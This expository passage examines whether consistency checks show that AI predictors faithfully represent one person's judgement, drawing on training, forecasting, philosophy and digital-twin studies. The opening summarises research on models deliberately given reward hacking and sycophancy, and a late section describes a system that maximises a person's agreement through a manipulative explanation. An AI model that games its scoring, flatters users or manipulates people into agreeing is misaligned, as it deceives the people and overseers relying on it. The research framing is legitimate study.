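Whether such training removes errors or makes them more permanent seems to depend on the error. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied this at the UK AI Security Institute with 108 models that they had deliberately given one of four flaws:

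- *Reward hacking* is exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored, for instance by writing a program that works only on the test cases.
- *Emergent misalignment* is broadly harmful behaviour that develops after training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice.
- *Spurious correlation* is relying on a misleading cue, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the ambience.
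- *Sycophancy* here meant agreeing with a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem.

They then applied seven methods of *consistency training*, which trains a model to give similar answers to related questions or across repeated attempts. Five methods trained the model on its own answers. One of these, for example, generated three answers and kept the one to which the model gave the highest probability. The other two methods used two versions of each question, one with a cue that tends to trigger the flaw and one without. One method trained the model to give the same answer to both versions, and the other trained its internal activations to match.

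| Flaw | Runs in which it became rarer | Average change from matching answers | Average change from matching activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −48.5 points | −55.2 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.5 points | −17.2 points |
| Spurious correlation | 50% | −13.2 points | +9.5 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +10.0 points | +18.8 points |

Africa and Mani explain this by distinguishing brittle flaws from stable ones. A brittle flaw appears only in some attempts or under some wordings, so making the answers agree tends to remove it. A stable flaw appears nearly every time, so training makes the remaining answers match the flawed one. Earlier researchers had used the two matching methods to make models less sycophantic. Their models were usually not sycophantic when the question contained no cue, so training spread that better answer to questions with a cue.

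Africa and Mani proved a more exact condition for methods that generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score s is flawed. If η(s) never falls as s rises, selection never makes flawed answers less common, and neither does choosing from more answers. If η(s) never rises as s rises, selection never makes flawed answers more common.

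Majority voting shows how this could affect Ana. Suppose the predictor wrongly puts the clinic first in 70% of attempts and correctly puts it sixth in the other 30%. The developer generates three answers, keeps the majority's, and trains the predictor until it gives each answer as often as the majority did. It will now be wrong

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 ≈ 78%

of the time, and after a second round of training, 88%. Meanwhile, the chance that two attempts disagree falls from 42% to 34% and then to 21%. The predictor becomes more consistent and less accurate. If it had started out wrong 40% of the time, the same two rounds would have reduced this to 28%. Nothing in the consistency score shows which of the two is happening.

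In the experiments, however, scores mostly had little to do with whether an answer was flawed. The probability η(s) usually varied by less than 10 percentage points, and in one test on reward hacking, skipping the selection worked about as well as choosing from up to 16 answers. Africa and Mani therefore think that most of the effect came from the new training examples as a whole, which differed from what the flawed model would usually write. Training a model on its own most likely answers, without any selection, also reduced reward hacking but didn't increase sycophancy. The increase in sycophancy may therefore have come from selecting or revising answers.

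The evidence that sycophancy is the more stable flaw is indirect. The answers of a small and a large model differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy, but that compares two models, not one model's answers under different wordings. The effect of consistency training also depended on the model. It increased sycophancy by 19.8 percentage points on average in versions of Llama without assistant training, but had almost no effect in versions with assistant training. In a few single runs with the largest models, reward hacking became more common.

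None of these experiments involved predicting an individual's judgements, so applying them to Ana is inference. Suppose that under one wording the predictor gives its default answer for retired nurses, which ranks the barriers second, and under another it gives Ana's considered judgement, which ranks them fourth. Training can make the two answers agree on second place or on fourth, and either result passes the check. Both answers may well end up at second place, because the model produces the default most readily.

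The training also makes passing the checks less informative. Without it, a predictor with no stable picture of Ana will often change its answer, so consistent answers are some evidence in the predictor's favour. Training can make the answers consistent without improving the picture of Ana, and then predictors with a lot of information about her and predictors with almost none both pass.

The tester should therefore ask the developer which checks were used in training and also run different ones, because a model can improve on one check and get worse on another, as De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues' small model did. New paraphrases of the training questions would be a weaker substitute, because a predictor that has learned to give the same default answer to a hundred wordings of a question will probably give it to the next one.

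## How much should a passed check raise confidence?

Suppose the organisers consider three possibilities before they test their predictor. It may be faithful, meaning that it matches Ana's considered judgement on nearly every comparison. It may be coherent but wrong, giving consistent answers that don't reflect her judgement. Or it may be noisy, so that its answers change with the wording. The starting probabilities and chances of passing in this table are illustrative.

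| | Before the test | Chance of passing | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 30% | 90% | 48% | 7% |
| Coherent but wrong | 30% | 90% | 48% | 7% |
| Noisy | 40% | 5% | 4% | 86% |

Even a faithful predictor sometimes fails, because its answers vary a little and a few pairs of wordings may differ in meaning. The last two columns follow from Bayes' rule. For a faithful predictor that passes, the calculation is

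(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 0.27 / 0.56 ≈ 48%.

A pass roughly doubles the odds that the predictor is faithful, while a failure divides them by almost six. Further passes add very little. A second one raises the probability to 49.9%, and no number of passes can lift it above 50%, because a predictor that is coherent but wrong passes just as often as a faithful one. If f is the starting probability of "faithful" and c that of "coherent but wrong", the ceiling is

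f / (f + c).

| Faithful | Coherent but wrong | Noisy | Faithful after one pass | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 40% | 48% | 50% |
| 45% | 15% | 40% | 72% | 75% |
| 15% | 45% | 40% | 24% | 25% |
| 10% | 10% | 80% | 41% | 50% |

In the last row, the organisers strongly suspect noise, so the first pass should raise their confidence a lot. But the ceiling is the same as in the first row, because it depends only on how f compares with c.

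The ceiling assumes that the two kinds of coherent predictor pass equally often, but their pass rates may differ slightly. Ana helped to choose the pairs of wordings, so a predictor with a coherent picture of somebody else might fail more often than a faithful one. If it passes 80% of the time and the faithful one 90%, ten independent passes raise the probability of "faithful" from 30% to about 76%. But a predictor that always falls back on its default for retired nurses may give steadier answers than one that weighs conflicting evidence about Ana. If those pass rates are reversed, ten passes lower the probability of "faithful" from 30% to about 24%. And if the developer has trained the predictor on the same check, even one with no settled picture of Ana may pass as often as the others, say 90% of the time, and a pass then leaves the probability unchanged.

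### When agreement is evidence

A predictor passes a check when its answers agree with each other. Philosophers have similarly asked when agreement between witnesses is a reason to believe what they say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* quotes C. I. Lewis's 1946 discussion of "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story". Lewis argued that their agreement can make the story very probable even if each witness alone is hardly worth believing, because there are so many false stories that liars would rarely pick the same one.

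Suppose the organisers ask Ana's friends which of the ten proposals she would rank first. Each friend is right 40% of the time and otherwise names one of the other nine at random. Before anyone answers, the clinic has a 10% chance of being her first choice. If one friend names the clinic, the chance rises to 40%. If a second friend independently names it, the chance rises to 80%, and a third raises it to 96%.

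This works only if the friends know something about Ana and reach their answers separately. If each of them picks a proposal at random, the chance stays at 10% however many name the clinic. If the second and third friends repeat the first friend's answer, the chance stays at 40%. If the second friend repeats the first friend's answer half the time and otherwise answers independently, their agreement raises the chance to only 47%, compared with 80% for two independent friends.

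Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, proved that agreement between independent witnesses adds nothing if each is worthless individually. Laurence BonJour, whose coherentism came up earlier, had thought that independence was enough. For two witnesses who both report A, the proof is short. Write E₁ and E₂ for their reports. If the reports are independent in the sense explained below, Bayes' rule gives

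P(A | E₁, E₂) / P(¬A | E₁, E₂) = [P(A) / P(¬A)] × [P(E₁ | A) / P(E₁ | ¬A)] × [P(E₂ | A) / P(E₂ | ¬A)].

A worthless witness is equally likely to report A whether A is true or false, so the last two fractions both equal 1 and the odds of A don't change.

Independence here means that once we know whether A is true, knowing one witness's report doesn't help us predict the other's. The reports can still be related when we don't know whether A is true. If one good witness says that Ana prefers the clinic, we should expect another good witness to say so too, because the first report makes it more likely that she does.

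Some philosophers reject these conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Huemer, who published an earlier version of the proof, now prefers weaker definitions. Under one of these, a witness lacks credibility if their report is no evidence for A when the other witness doesn't make the same report. Huemer showed that agreement can then raise the probability of A. But such a witness can still provide some information about A, so this result doesn't help a predictor whose answers contain no information about Ana.

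### Why coherence has no fixed exchange rate

A predictor's coherence can't, in general, be converted into a probability that its claims are true. Bovens and Hartmann (2006) show this in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, even for independent, equally reliable witnesses. They use "coherence" for how well a set of claims hangs together. This takes more than passing consistency checks, since ten unrelated claims can be free of contradiction without hanging together.

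They measure a witness's reliability by

r = 1 − P(report | false) / P(report | true),

which is 0 for a worthless witness and 1 for one who never reports anything false. Suppose two witnesses each make one claim. Write a₀ for the probability, before they speak, that both claims are true, a₁ for the probability that exactly one is false and a₂ for the probability that both are. After they speak, the probability that both claims are true is

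a₀ / [a₀ + a₁(1 − r) + a₂(1 − r)²].

Bovens and Hartmann compare two pairs of claims:

| | a₀ | a₁ | a₂ | Both true if r = 0.9 | Both true if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 20% | 70% | 10% | 74% | 35% |
| Second pair | 10% | 10% | 80% | 85% | 29% |

The second pair is more likely to be true than the first if the witnesses are reliable, but less likely if they are less reliable. So whichever pair we call more coherent will be less likely to be true than the other at some level of reliability. The pairs start with different chances of being true, but the reversal doesn't depend on this. Bovens and Hartmann also found it between two sets of three claims that start with equal chances.

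We therefore need to know how reliable the individual reports are before we can use their coherence to estimate how likely the claims are to be true. The organisers don't know how reliable a predictor's individual reports of Ana's considered judgement are.

### One predictor is close to one witness

Answers from a single model don't meet the independence condition, because the same parameters produce all of them, usually from the same information about Ana. Bovens and Hartmann point out that sources that act in unison are indistinguishable from a single source. Suppose a predictor as good as one of Ana's friends names the clinic, then names it again in 95% of paraphrases, whether or not the first answer was right. The second answer's fraction is 0.95 / 0.95 = 1, so the chance that Ana would rank the clinic first stays at 40%.

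Answers to different questions aren't independent either, because one false belief about Ana, such as that she always puts health first, can shape all of them.

The dependence is only partial because a model's answers also vary at random, so the average of ten answers may well be more accurate than one.

### Forecasting, where the truth arrives later

With forecasts of public events, researchers can wait and see whether consistent predictors were right. Paleka and colleagues compared forecasters built on eight language models, with and without step-by-step reasoning. They used 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 based on news articles, all with answers that became known in mid-2024. They measured accuracy by the *Brier score*, the average of

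(p − y)²,

where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. They measured inconsistency by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts.

The table gives the correlation between inconsistency and Brier score for some of the ten checks. A positive number means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

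| Check | Forecasting websites | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Both of two events happening | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check requires, for example, that the probability of a drought, multiplied by the probability that food prices rise if there is a drought, equals the probability of both. It was the only check whose correlation with accuracy exceeded 0.9, and it did so on only one set of questions. It may be a better indicator of accuracy because it is harder to pass without knowing anything. Always answering 50% fails it, for instance, because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. The paraphrase check is the closest to those Ana's tester uses, and its correlation with accuracy on the news questions was weak.

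Paleka and colleagues attribute part of the correlation between consistency and forecasting accuracy to better models doing better on both. A model's error rate on a general knowledge test, which does not measure consistency, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with its Brier score on the two sets of questions. They also tested few forecasters, all now old, and left out any that did worse than always answering 50%.

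### Removing contradictions does not add information

Making forecasts more consistent does not necessarily make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a program that took a question, wrote a related one such as its negation, had GPT-4o-mini forecast both, and replaced the answers with a consistent compromise. Repeating this up to four times made the forecasts more consistent on the check the program used, but didn't reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other checks.

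Repairing an inconsistent prediction can achieve little by itself. The predictor in an earlier example gave a probability of 0.7 that Ana would rank the clinic above the night bus, and 0.5 that she would not. The nearest probabilities that add up to 1 are 0.6 and 0.4. Switching to them reduces the sum of the two squared errors from 0.34 to 0.32 if she would rank the clinic higher, and from 0.74 to 0.72 if she would rank the bus higher. The reduction is 0.02 either way, so the repair provides no evidence about which she would rank higher. It also makes one of the two probabilities less accurate in either case.

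In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) improved both the consistency and accuracy of forecasts from GPT-5.1, which could search the web. For each question, another model wrote several related ones: its negation, sometimes a set of alternatives of which exactly one had to happen, and a series in which each event implied the next, such as winning an election by at least 5% and by at least 1%. GPT-5.1 answered each question separately and explained its reasoning. A smaller model then read all the forecasts and explanations in the group and revised the forecasts. Yuan and colleagues had trained it on past questions to make accurate, consistent forecasts that stayed close to the originals.

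On 1,587 new questions, the Brier score fell by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138, and the measures of inconsistency fell by 82–90%. The team also tested other methods and versions of their own method with parts removed. The last column of this table covers forecasts for sets of events of which exactly one must happen, including an event and its negation.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in inconsistency |
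|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% |
| Trained without a reward for consistency | −9.7% | −52% |
| Trained on repeated answers to one question, without related questions | −8.9% | −58% |
| Trained without the explanations | −2.7% | −82% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% | −42% |
| Nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1, told to make its forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% |

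Two methods removed every contradiction, but one made the forecasts slightly more accurate and the other made them less accurate. The version with no reward for consistency and the version that never saw related questions were both about as accurate as the full method. Without the explanations, the trained model still removed most of the inconsistency but lost most of the gain in accuracy. Yuan and colleagues argue that the explanations help because they contain the evidence behind each forecast, which the model can use to choose between conflicting forecasts. The improvement in accuracy seems to have come more from that evidence and from training on real outcomes than from consistency.

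### Why a correlation across predictors does not vouch for one of them

Consistency and accuracy may go together across models because both improve with a model's general ability. Similarly, among schoolchildren of different ages, those with bigger feet tend to read better because they are older and have had more lessons. But a pupil's shoe size is poor evidence that she can read a particular book, and giving her larger shoes won't help her read it. A passed check may likewise be poor evidence that a particular prediction is accurate, and making a model more consistent may not make it more accurate.

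Even when consistency and accuracy are strongly correlated, a more consistent predictor can be less accurate. In Paleka and colleagues' study, the correlation for all the checks combined was 0.62, which means that differences in consistency account for about 38% of the variation in accuracy. A correlation also only describes how predictors compare with each other, so it can be high when all of them are inaccurate. If five predictors get 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 of Ana's 45 comparisons right, and the better ones are also more consistent, the correlation could be perfect even though the best predictor gets fewer right than coin flips would on average.

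The correlation between passing a check and accuracy may also disappear once most predictors pass, as eight of the nine models did with paraphrased survey questions. Once developers choose or train models to pass a check, its past correlation with accuracy is a poor guide to how accurate those models will be. Paleka and colleagues warn of a similar problem with using their measures for training.

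The organisers also can't assume that the forecasting results apply to Ana, for three reasons. First, the outcomes of public events eventually become known, so Yuan and colleagues could train their model on thousands of past forecasts and discover that one of their repairs made things worse. But nobody can calculate a Brier score for a prediction of someone's considered judgement if that person never considered the question.

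The second is that forecasters share a subject. A model that understands elections better should make more consistent and more accurate forecasts, because the same knowledge helps with both. But a model can become more consistent about retired nurses without learning anything about Ana. Peng and colleagues' digital twins, for instance, were hardly more accurate with 500 answers about a person than with none. If general ability makes predictors more consistent while their knowledge of Ana stays the same, the correlation between consistency and accuracy could be close to zero.

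Third, the rules of probability apply to every forecast, but a predictor can fail a framing check because it correctly predicts that the difference in wording matters to Ana.

### Coherence and correspondence in psychology

Psychologists have long disagreed about how much consistency matters for good judgement. In *Introduction to the special issue*, Dunwoody (2009) summarises Kenneth Hammond's distinction between two standards. *Coherence* criteria test judgements against logic or another formal model, and *correspondence* criteria test them against the facts. Hammond wanted researchers to accept both equally.

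Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, argue that researchers have relied too heavily on coherence. They imagine somebody who gives a 99% probability that HIV does not cause AIDS and a 1% probability that it does. These beliefs are coherent but disastrous for anyone deciding whether to provide treatment. Somebody who gives a 99.9% probability that HIV causes AIDS and a 1% probability that it doesn't is incoherent, but would make far better decisions.

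They also looked for evidence that incoherence harms people outside thought experiments. They found 107 articles on money pumps, the trades that could exploit somebody like Maurice, but none showed a real person being repeatedly exploited through cyclic choices. They then searched for work on preference reversals, in which people choose one lottery over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. Only four of 1,036 articles tested whether these reversals cost people money, and in those four, people soon made fewer reversals or lost less through them. In one, the share of reversals fell from 33% to below 5% after nine rounds of trading.

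Arkes and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of evidence that incoherence does harm doesn't prove it is harmless. Most of the studies they found had never looked for harm, so their search is better evidence of what researchers assumed than of how much harm incoherence does.

Evidence relevant to Ana's case comes from *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians* (Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer, 2016), which reports a survey of 125 academics, nearly all economists, about a blood test for prostate cancer. They estimated how common the disease is, how often the test gives the right result for people with and without it, and how likely a person with a given result is to have it. These estimates could be checked for consistency using Bayes' rule and for accuracy against medical research. The correlation between consistency and accuracy was zero, and the most consistent economist had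 the least accurate beliefs. This group may be unusual, because economists learn Bayes' rule whether or not they know anything about cancer. In a large geopolitical forecasting tournament, by contrast, the most accurate forecasters were also more coherent than the rest.

A method can also be accurate without being coherent. *Coherence and correspondence in engineering design* mentions a rule of thumb called take-the-best, which can violate transitivity but outperforms linear regression under some conditions. Linear regression, a standard statistical method, never violates transitivity.

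The dispute is easier to settle for a predictor of Ana's considered judgement than for human rationality in general. The predictor's task is to match what she would conclude, so correspondence is the standard. Coherence is useful as a sign of correspondence, and also because the organisers need a single ranking.

### Giving consistent forecasters more weight

Coherence has proved useful for combining the opinions of many people. In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013) asked forecasters several related questions and weighted each person's forecasts by how consistent their answers were. Suppose three people estimate the chance of a flood next year and, separately, the chance of no flood. The first says 70% and 30%, the second 60% and 40%, and the third 30% and 90%. The third person's answers add up to 120%, so the method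 first adjusts them to 20% and 80%. The simple average for a flood is then 50%. Giving the third person half as much weight as each of the others, because their original answers were inconsistent, raises the average to 56%.

According to *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018), Karvetski and colleagues found that making each person's answers consistent improved accuracy, and weighting people by their consistency improved it further. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* tested a related method on nearly half a million estimates that about 16,000 people made about the 2008 American presidential election. The method weighted people by two measures of their likely credibility, and its combined forecasts were significantly more accurate than those produced by adjusting the estimates for consistency without weights.

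These results don't conflict with the study of economists. Weighting helps if consistent people are even slightly more accurate on average, because individual errors partly cancel out in a large group. It doesn't require any particular consistent person to be right.

The organisers could use the same method with several predictors of Ana's judgement. Suppose they have ten, in the same proportions as the first example, with three faithful, three coherent but wrong, and four noisy. Weighting by consistency mostly removes the noisy ones. If the three wrong but coherent ones each misunderstand Ana in a different way, the faithful ones will stand out because only they agree with each other. But if the wrong ones all rely on the same stereotype of retired nurses, the organisers will have two groups of three, each in full agreement, and the predictions won't show which group describes Ana correctly.

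## What evidence from the person can tell a faithful prediction from a merely coherent one?

To choose between two groups of predictors, each agreed on its own coherent ranking, the organisers need a test whose results depend on Ana and would differ between the groups.

### Answers the predictor has not seen

The simplest test is to ask Ana some questions, hide her answers from the predictor, and count how many it gets right. Researchers call these *held-out* answers. A predictor with a coherent picture of somebody else will do badly if that person would have answered differently.

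People don't always repeat their own answers, so researchers often divide a predictor's accuracy by the person's own consistency. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. A language model then read each transcript and answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, as that person would. The participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart. The first version of the study became known for reporting that the simulations reproduced people's answers 85% as accurately as people reproduced their own. In the revised version, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, the simulations were right 69.4% of the time and people matched their own answers 79.5% of the time, which gives

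69.4 / 79.5 ≈ 87%.

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) report a similar figure in *Twin-2K-500*. They asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions over three sessions, and repeated 88 of them in a fourth. Digital twins given the other answers scored 71.72% on the repeated questions, about 88% of the 81.72% that the people themselves scored.

These ratios sound as if the model knows each person almost as well as they know themselves. But random guessing scored 59.17% on Toubia and colleagues' questions, because their measure gives partial credit for near misses, and that alone is a ratio of 72%. A fairer score starts from what a predictor could achieve without knowing anything about the person. If a is the predictor's accuracy, b the accuracy of such a baseline and r the person's own consistency, the share of the gap that the predictor closes is

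(a − b) / (r − b).

For Park and colleagues' study, b can be the accuracy of always giving the sample's most common answer.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Ratio to people's own consistency | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Model with demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Model with interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Model with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |

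The interviews clearly gave the model information about individuals, though some of it was easy to find. Park and colleagues removed questions that overlapped with the interview, but the transcripts still contained explicit answers to about one question in ten and a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten.

The twins in Twin-2K-500 look much worse on this kind of comparison. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, predicted each participant's answer to a question from the average answer of the other participants. This reached 92.6% of people's own consistency, while the twins reached 89.0%. The average has an advantage because it uses other people's answers to the same question, which the twins didn't have. But it gives nearly the same prediction for everyone, so a high ratio doesn't require knowing anything about the individual.

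Ahn and colleagues then subtracted the average answer to each question and looked at how individuals differed from it. Some people give higher ratings than others to almost everything, but most of the stable differences concerned particular questions. Only these question-specific differences affect a ranking, since adding a point to all of Ana's ratings would leave her order of proposals unchanged. The twins recovered about a tenth of the question-specific differences, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%. On ten questions about support for policies, the ones most like Ana's, the twins recovered roughly a quarter.

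### How stable are the answers themselves?

The ratio can exceed 100%. Suppose Ana has a settled view on a yes-or-no question and gives it 90% of the time. Two of her answers will match in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases, but a predictor that always gives her settled view will match her answers 90% of the time, a ratio of 90/82, or about 110%.

People's moral judgements vary quite a lot over time. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, had 288 people rate six dilemmas in which one person's death would save five, and rate them again about a week later. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66. On the seven-point scale, 49% of the ratings changed, and 14% moved from "should do it" to "should not" or the reverse.

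There was little evidence that people had thought the dilemmas over between sessions, which might have made these changes a sign of considered judgement. When 241 participants came back for a third session, the changes had generally not lasted, and people who had changed a rating once were more likely to change it again. Participants who said that thinking or discussion had changed their minds accounted for only about 17% of the changes between the first two sessions. The retest therefore seems to measure mostly how unsteady people's responses are. It can't show what they would conclude after studying a question, and neither can held-out answers collected by telephone.

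When someone can no longer answer questions, as with some hospital patients, their old writing can take the place of new answers. *Beyond Recall* (Gulaya, 2026) split 14 historical autobiographies in half, gave a model material from the first half, and asked how the author would respond to situations in the second. Other models scored the predictions against what the author had written. A commenter on *AI that represents you can’t be neutral*, Gulaya's shorter account of the test, objects that people write autobiographies late in life and all at once, so the first half may reveal what is in the second. Letters or diary entries would be better, if the predictor sees only the earlier ones.

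### Does the predictor use this person's data?

A predictor may get Ana's answers right because most people would give them. The tester should therefore run the same model with no information about her, and again with somebody else's information. *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?* (2026) reports that giving a model another person's attributes made it worse at predicting where someone would go next, but giving it the right attributes worked no better than giving it none. A tester who had compared only the right attributes with the wrong ones would have concluded that the right ones helped.

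Di Cursi and colleagues had models fill in a personality questionnaire from people's Facebook posts, and also scored random draws from the general population's distribution. On openness to experience, the draws were off by 0.68 points on average, compared with 0.50 for GPT-4. Beating the draws doesn't by itself show personal knowledge, because GPT-4 was off by only 0.58 when it saw no posts. Random draws are also a weak baseline. If scores follow a bell curve, always guessing the population average reduces the error by a factor of √2, here to about 0.48, which is slightly lower than GPT-4's error with the posts.

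Di Cursi and colleagues conclude that a low average error is not evidence that a model is using information about the individual. When they gave the models each user's real personality scores instead of the posts, most still couldn't answer faithfully for users at both ends of the scale, so for those models at least, the posts can't have been the only problem. GPT-4 could do this for extraversion and neuroticism. Park and colleagues' results suggest that newer models make better use of what people say about themselves.

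More data about the person doesn't necessarily help either. *Answering the persona, not the person* cites an analysis in which twins were slightly more accurate with demographic facts alone (0.765) than with 500 of the person's own answers (0.757), and Peng and colleagues also found almost no difference. A predictor for Ana should also beat one given only her age and the fact that she is a retired nurse.

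Choosing whose data to swap in is harder than it sounds. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model that sorts news articles into 15 categories with the help of a user's earlier articles.

| Earlier articles given to the model | Accuracy | Advantage of the user's own articles |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% | – |
| Other users' articles, matched for category and content | 78.4% | 0.9 points |
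| A similar user's | 75.8% | 3.6 points |
| A random user's | 69.2% | 10.1 points |
| None, in a model trained without any | 77.1% | 2.3 points |
| None, in a model trained to expect them | 74.5% | 4.8 points |

Replacing a user's data with a random user's produces a large gap in performance, but mostly because the random user writes about other topics. Category labels alone, without any text, reproduced 86% of that gap. For users who were not in the training data, the advantage of their own articles over a similar user's fell to 0.65 points, which could be chance. The last two rows also exaggerate what the personal data contribute, because a model trained to rely on such data does unusually badly when the tester removes them.

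Ana's letters often mention hospitals. If the tester replaces them with a farmer's letters, the predictions will get worse even if the predictor has learned only that she worked in a hospital. The replacement letters should come from another retired nurse in the same city who writes about the same things. *PRIME* (2025) reports that its system did worse even with the most similar user's history in place of the user's own, but there were only 40 other users to choose from, so the most similar one may not have been very similar.

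This test can also fail a good predictor. If the other nurse agrees with Ana about everything, the other nurse's letters will produce equally good predictions. The tester should use questions that the two women answered differently, and check whose answers the predictions match.

Park and colleagues similarly compared their simulations with the model's default, a simulation of nobody in particular. Simulations given only demographic facts matched the default 75% of the time and the real person 61% of the time. Simulations given interviews and survey answers matched the default 64% of the time and the real person 73% of the time. If a predictor matches its own default more often than it matches Ana, it is probably describing the default.

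### Having Ana think through a few questions

To test the predictions directly, Ana has to reach a considered judgement on some of the pairs herself. Ought estimates that a carefully researched judgement takes five hours, so all 45 pairs would take her 225 hours, but five pairs would take only 25.

Suppose the organisers have four coherent rankings: her answers on the telephone, the default for a retired nurse, and the predictions of two models. The tester picks five pairs of options on which the rankings split two against two, because those pairs help most in choosing between the rankings. Pairs on which all four agree can't help with that choice.

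| Pair | Telephone | Nurse default | First model | Second model | Ana after study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic or bus | Clinic | Clinic | Bus | Bus | Bus |
| Clinic or barriers | Clinic | Clinic | Barriers | Barriers | Barriers |
| Bus or barriers | Bus | Barriers | Barriers | Bus | Barriers |
| Library or playground | Library | Playground | Library | Playground | Library |
| Library or street lights | Library | Street lights | Library | Street lights | Street lights |
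| Matches with Ana | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | – |

Two well-chosen pairs could separate four rankings if Ana's answers were perfectly reliable. With these five, any two of the rankings differ on at least three pairs, so a single careless answer can't make the wrong one match best. Suppose each ranking starts with a 25% chance of being right, and the right one agrees with each of her answers 90% of the time. The first model's ranking then has a probability of

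0.9⁴ × 0.1 / (0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9³ × 0.1² + 0.9² × 0.1³ + 0.9 × 0.1⁴) ≈ 89%.

This calculation treats Ana's answers as independent and assumes that one of the four rankings is right. If none of them is right, the test only finds the closest of the four. The organisers have considered only four of the 3,628,800 possible rankings, and 100,800 rankings fit Ana's five answers.

Getting four out of five right also doesn't mean that the first model is right about 80% of all the pairs, because the tester picked pairs on which the candidates disagreed. To estimate overall accuracy, the tester needs pairs chosen at random, and five are too few for a good estimate. A predictor that is wrong on 45% of pairs would still get all five right about 5% of the time.

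A random sample may also contain only easy questions. Suppose 40 of the 45 pairs are easy, and the other five are close comparisons that decide which proposal comes first. A random sample of five pairs will include none of the close ones 54% of the time. Letting Ana skip pairs that would take too long could make this worse, so the organisers should draw the sample first and not allow substitutions.

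Predictors are likely to do worst on close comparisons. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people, over three to five sessions, which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. When people saw the same pair again, they changed their answer 6–20% of the time on average, and more often if each patient had several advantages over the other. Models trained on people's choices had error rates 5 to 16 percentage points higher for those whose answers and ways of deciding were least stable.

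Some participants also came to rely on fewer facts about the patients. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired, and Keswani and colleagues point out that choices alone can't show which. If Ana's answer changes after she studies a pair, the tester should ask her what changed it. She should also answer a few other pairs twice, a week apart, without studying them. If those answers change just as often, studying may not have caused the changes.

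### Asking Ana whether she agrees

The organisers could also show Ana the predicted ranking and the reasons for it, and ask whether she would conclude the same. This takes minutes instead of hours, and she might immediately notice that the prediction fits a typical nurse better than it fits her. But people in the choice blindness experiments defended opinions they had never expressed, so her agreement could be very weak evidence that the prediction is faithful.

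It means even less if the predictor has tried to obtain it. In *Legitimate Deliberation*, Abram Demski, who works on AI alignment, defines *endorsement* roughly as follows. Alice endorses Bob's opinion on a claim x if she expects to adopt it when she learns what it is:

P_Alice(x | P_Bob(x) = p) = p.

A system could learn to predict what people will endorse, then search for whatever they would endorse most. Demski argues that endorsing the result makes no sense, because it probably exploits some flaw in how people decide whom to trust. Suppose Ana would accept the right ranking with a plain explanation 85% of the time, and most wrong ones 30% of the time. Among a thousand wrong rankings, one may come with a story about a night nurse so moving that she would accept it 95% of the time. A system that maximises her agreement will show her that one. If she knew how the system had chosen it, she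 would have good reason to withdraw her agreement.

Demski proposes aiming instead for *legitimacy*, meaning the standards of reasoning that people ought to endorse rather than the ones they do. Agreement obtained by manipulation wouldn't count. But Demski expects legitimacy to be as complicated as human values, and lists dozens of possible signs of it, such as valid logic and whether people have had a chance to object. A commenter adds that people's ideas of legitimacy conflict too. Demski also mentions a more modest precaution, *quantilizing*, which here would mean picking at random from the explanations Ana is fairly likely to accept, instead of always choosing the one she is most likely to accept. That makes the night nurse's story less likely to appear but doesn't exclude it.

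Persuasion isn't always a fault, since a week of study could also change Ana's mind. If the prediction is that she would drop the clinic to sixth because it is short of staff, she may first learn of the shortage from the predictor's explanation. The tester can separate the effect of the fact from that of the argument by giving her only the staffing figures from the clinic's own report and asking her to rank the proposals again. If she drops the clinic without having seen the prediction, that is much better evidence for the prediction than her agreement with it would be.

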